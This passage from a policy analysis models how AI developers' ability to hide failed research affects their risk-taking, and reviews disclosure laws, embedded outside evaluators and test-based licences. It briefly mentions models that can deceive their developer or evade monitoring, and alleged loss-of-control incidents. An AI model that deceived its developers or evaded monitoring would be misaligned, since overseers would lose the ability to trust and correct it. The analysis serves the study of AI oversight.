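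Suppose a developer cares only about what others believe its project is worth to the company, and can prove the result half the time. The table compares its choices when it can hide failures with its choices when good and bad results are equally likely to become public. The figures in brackets are the average value to the developer minus the average harm to others.

| Available projects | Choice if failures can be hidden | Choice if they cannot |
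|---|---|---|
| A harmless 4, or a gamble on 0 or 6 that does harm of 10 if it fails | The gamble (−2) | The 4 (4) |
| A harmless 4, or a gamble on 0 or 10 that does harm of 10 if it fails | The gamble (0) | The gamble (0) |
| A certain 4 that always does harm of 2, or a harmless gamble on 0 or 6 | The gamble (3) | The 4 (2) |

In the first row, hiding failures leaves the developer worse off by 1 and other people worse off by 5. Publishing every result would prevent both losses, but it would not help in the second row, where the gamble is better for the developer but harms others. There, the developer would choose differently only if it bore some of that harm, for example through liability.

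The third row could describe an ambitious safety technique that may fail. Selective reporting makes such a project more attractive, so a bias towards risk, as the model defines it, can make the public safer.

Harmful failures are also harder to hide than disappointing ones, because the victims have their own evidence. If victims exposed a quarter of the failures of the gamble on 0 or 6, the developer would have no reason to prefer that gamble to the certain 4, just as when a challenger has that much access. But outsiders may not notice near misses. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The more of these incidents had been unknown outside OpenAI, the more they would support the theory's assumption that failures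 can stay hidden.

### When a dangerous result is also good publicity

The model assumes that the sender always wants the receiver to believe the outcome is higher. An AI developer's aim is less clear when it reports on a dangerous capability. Strong hacking skills, for example, can attract customers but also lead regulators to intervene. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

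Such restrictions can remove the preference for risk. Suppose the certain 4 and the gamble on 0 or 6 measure a model's capability, and the developer's payoff equals the capability others believe the model has. If that belief is 5 or more, regulators impose restrictions that reduce the payoff by c. When everyone expects the 4, a developer that secretly gambled and got a 6 can show it and receive 6 − c, or stay silent and receive 4. The developer still benefits from gambling if c is 1, but once c reaches 2, it gains nothing by showing the 6 and so has no reason to gamble.

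If the developer's fear of restrictions outweighed its hope of sales at every level of capability, it would publish low danger scores and hide high ones. It would then prefer a project that might prove either very safe or very dangerous to one known to be moderately dangerous, because it could hide the result if the danger turned out to be high.

This ambiguity mostly concerns capabilities that have legitimate uses. Few customers would want a model because it can deceive its developer or evade monitoring, so it is much clearer what the developer wants others to believe about those capabilities.

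### Other influences on research choices

Outsiders can see some decisions, such as whether a company releases a model or delays it. A developer that wants to look sensible may choose what investors already favour, even if its private results support a different choice. This would make research more conventional, but not necessarily less dangerous.

Competition can push developers towards riskier research even when no one hides a result. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries stop together under terms that others can verify. A company that takes more risk because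 it fears losing a race would still do so if it had to publish everything. Hiding failures could add to the problem because rivals may then repeat them.

These influences make the effect of selective reporting hard to measure. If a new disclosure law covered only some developers, researchers might be able to compare them with the rest. New York's law, for instance, places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But few companies train the most powerful models, and those above the threshold would differ from those below it in other ways. Researchers would also need internal records of the experiments each company started, because companies publish only a selection of them.

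### What current rules change

No rule in the table requires developers to publish the results of all their research. The rules differ mainly in who receives the evidence and what prompts the developer to provide it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders get | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement | Documents and model access for the European Commission | Much of what the public sees |
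| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Safety reports for the EU's AI Office | Whether to sign |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | Much of what the framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours | Many of the tests, and whether to release the model |
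| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits of compliance | Much of what the auditor checks against |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Which auditor, and on what terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Early projects at Anthropic and OpenAI | Reports by people with inside access | Access and some redactions |

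New York's law comes closest to requiring publication whatever the result. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a report before they release a new or substantially changed model. The report must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, whether the danger scores are low or high.

But the duty begins with a release. A developer that tries a long shot and fails may have nothing to release, so the failure never appears in a report, while a success does. This affects the choice between projects much as selective disclosure does. The law does cover some unreleased models, because every three months large developers must also send a state office called DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

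Incident reports may also stay out of public view. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that the law exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The state could still act on what it learned, which would discourage dangerous projects. But investors who never saw the reports would be no more suspicious when a company disclosed nothing, so the desire to impress them would give the company as much reason to gamble as before.

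Either kind of duty may discourage a developer from finding out about problems. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that give it good reason to think so. A company that monitors its models less will learn such facts later. Similarly, a safety report can include only the assessments that the developer carried out.

The law limits this incentive in two ways. Members of the public can report suspected incidents to DIGIT, and large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the framework must cover risk assessments, decisions on releasing models and third-party evaluation, so a company that stopped testing could break its own published rules. But the fines are small. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3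 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the fine for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

The Paypers also compares the neighbouring laws. Illinois requires independent audits of safety compliance, which could catch a developer that skips tests it promised to run but would do less about one that promised few tests. California's law protects whistleblowers, which gives outsiders another possible source of bad news. An employee who knows about a failed project can act as the challenger, although no company can predict how often that will happen.

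The EU does more to remove the advantage of not knowing. Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, so a developer gains less by avoiding a test that the regulator can run anyway. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, also promise to send the AI Office reports on the safety of their most capable models. Like New York's incident reports, this evidence affects investors' beliefs only if investors see it.

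The White House accord creates no such powers. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company can legally abandon the pledge if it dislikes what its auditor finds.

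### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of an employee. An evaluator who publishes every result it finds has a simple effect in the main model. Suppose it learns and publishes a project's outcome with probability e before the developer gets its reward. The receiver then knows the truth with that probability, and otherwise everything is as before. The developer behaves as if its weight on the truth were

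α + (1 − α)e.

A developer that cares only about what others believe, and can prove its results half the time, chooses the certain 4 over the gamble on 0 or 6 only if e, the chance that an impartial evaluator has evidence, is at least one third. A challenger who revealed only failures needed evidence a quarter of the time. The impartial evaluator needs it more often because it also publicises successes, which makes the gamble more attractive.

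Evaluators increase e only if they can examine the relevant project, publish bad news as readily as good, and do so in time. The agreements differ considerably on these points.

| Evaluator | Developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team | No veto over findings on risk, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
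| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and internal-only models are excluded |

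METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the broadest access of the four. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

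OpenAI announced its first four evaluators in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. The complete findings will go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

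The restriction on internal models favours good news even though it applies to good and bad results alike, because OpenAI can announce a success with an internal model itself, while the evaluator cannot reveal a failure. From investors' point of view, e is zero for these models, which customers also cannot test.

Other terms make it harder to hide bad news by staying silent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Readers can then infer bad news from a refusal, much as buyers infer a low count when a seller who has counted his apples leaves the number off the box. The inference is weaker here because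 a company may also refuse for security reasons.

An evaluator's report comes too late if the developer has already profited from the belief it would correct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay may protect the public when a finding could help attackers, but it would weaken the report's effect on research choices if the company raised money in the meantime.

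Critics think OpenAI has retreated from its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees are useful because they know about problems an evaluator would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

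Developers also choose their evaluators, which puts the evaluators' independence in question. An evaluator that expects to be invited back may hesitate to publish bad news, and the chance of publication would then depend on the result again. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business between evaluator and developer.

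Some arrangements meet these conditions better than others. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group.

Readers have rarely had enough information to judge these matters. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and only three gave any about how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The new agreements improve on this because their terms are largely public.

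In an earlier review, METR (2026) assessed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI models automating research. It published its original review and an update, with an appendix on the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. Even without a permanent place inside the company, METR therefore let readers see some of what changed under outside pressure.

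Even a determined evaluator may miss a great deal. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In the model, an evaluator who looks at a failed project but does not recognise the failure has no evidence.

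### Licences that depend on test results

All these arrangements try to reveal what the developer knows. A regulator could instead tie the developer's income to a test in a way that makes unsafe companies stay away. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a system of licences for this purpose. Each provider pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence, which sets the highest price it may charge for each possible test result. The regulator designs the licences so that

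- a provider that breaks the rules cannot expect to recover its fee from any of them
- a provider that follows the rules can expect to make a profit from at least one.

Suppose a system must behave safely in more than 80% of cases, and the regulator tests it on one case picked at random. The provider pays a fee of 100 to enter, then earns 125 from the licence if the system passes and nothing if it fails. A provider whose system is safe 90% of the time would earn 112.5 on average, which is more than the fee, so it enters. If the system were safe 70% of the time, the provider would earn 87.5 on average and stay out.

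The regulator does not have to tell providers apart, and the provider has no result to withhold. The provider stakes its money before the test, so a bad result costs it as much as an honest report would. This resembles a high weight on the truth, except that the truth here is the test result rather than the final value of the research.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues prove that such licences exist only for rules that forbid every random mixture of two forbidden systems. The set of forbidden systems must also include its boundary. A checklist can easily fail the first condition. Suppose a system must score above 70% on each of two tests. One system scores 100% and 50%, and another scores 50% and 100%, so both fail. A provider that sends each user to one of them at random averages 75% on both tests and passes, without improving either system. The regulator could forbid such mixtures, but then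 it would also turn away an honest provider whose single system scores 75% on both.

The scheme also needs a test that the provider cannot secretly repeat. In the first example, the owner of the 70% system would have a 91% chance of passing at least once in two tries. If only the better result counted, the owner would earn 113.75 on average and enter the market after all.

Licences of this kind determine which systems reach the market, so they affect research only indirectly. A developer has less reason to build an unsafe system if it expects to be unable to sell it. But it could still raise money by showing investors its early successes, then abandon the project before the licensing test, and the licence would not reveal the failure.
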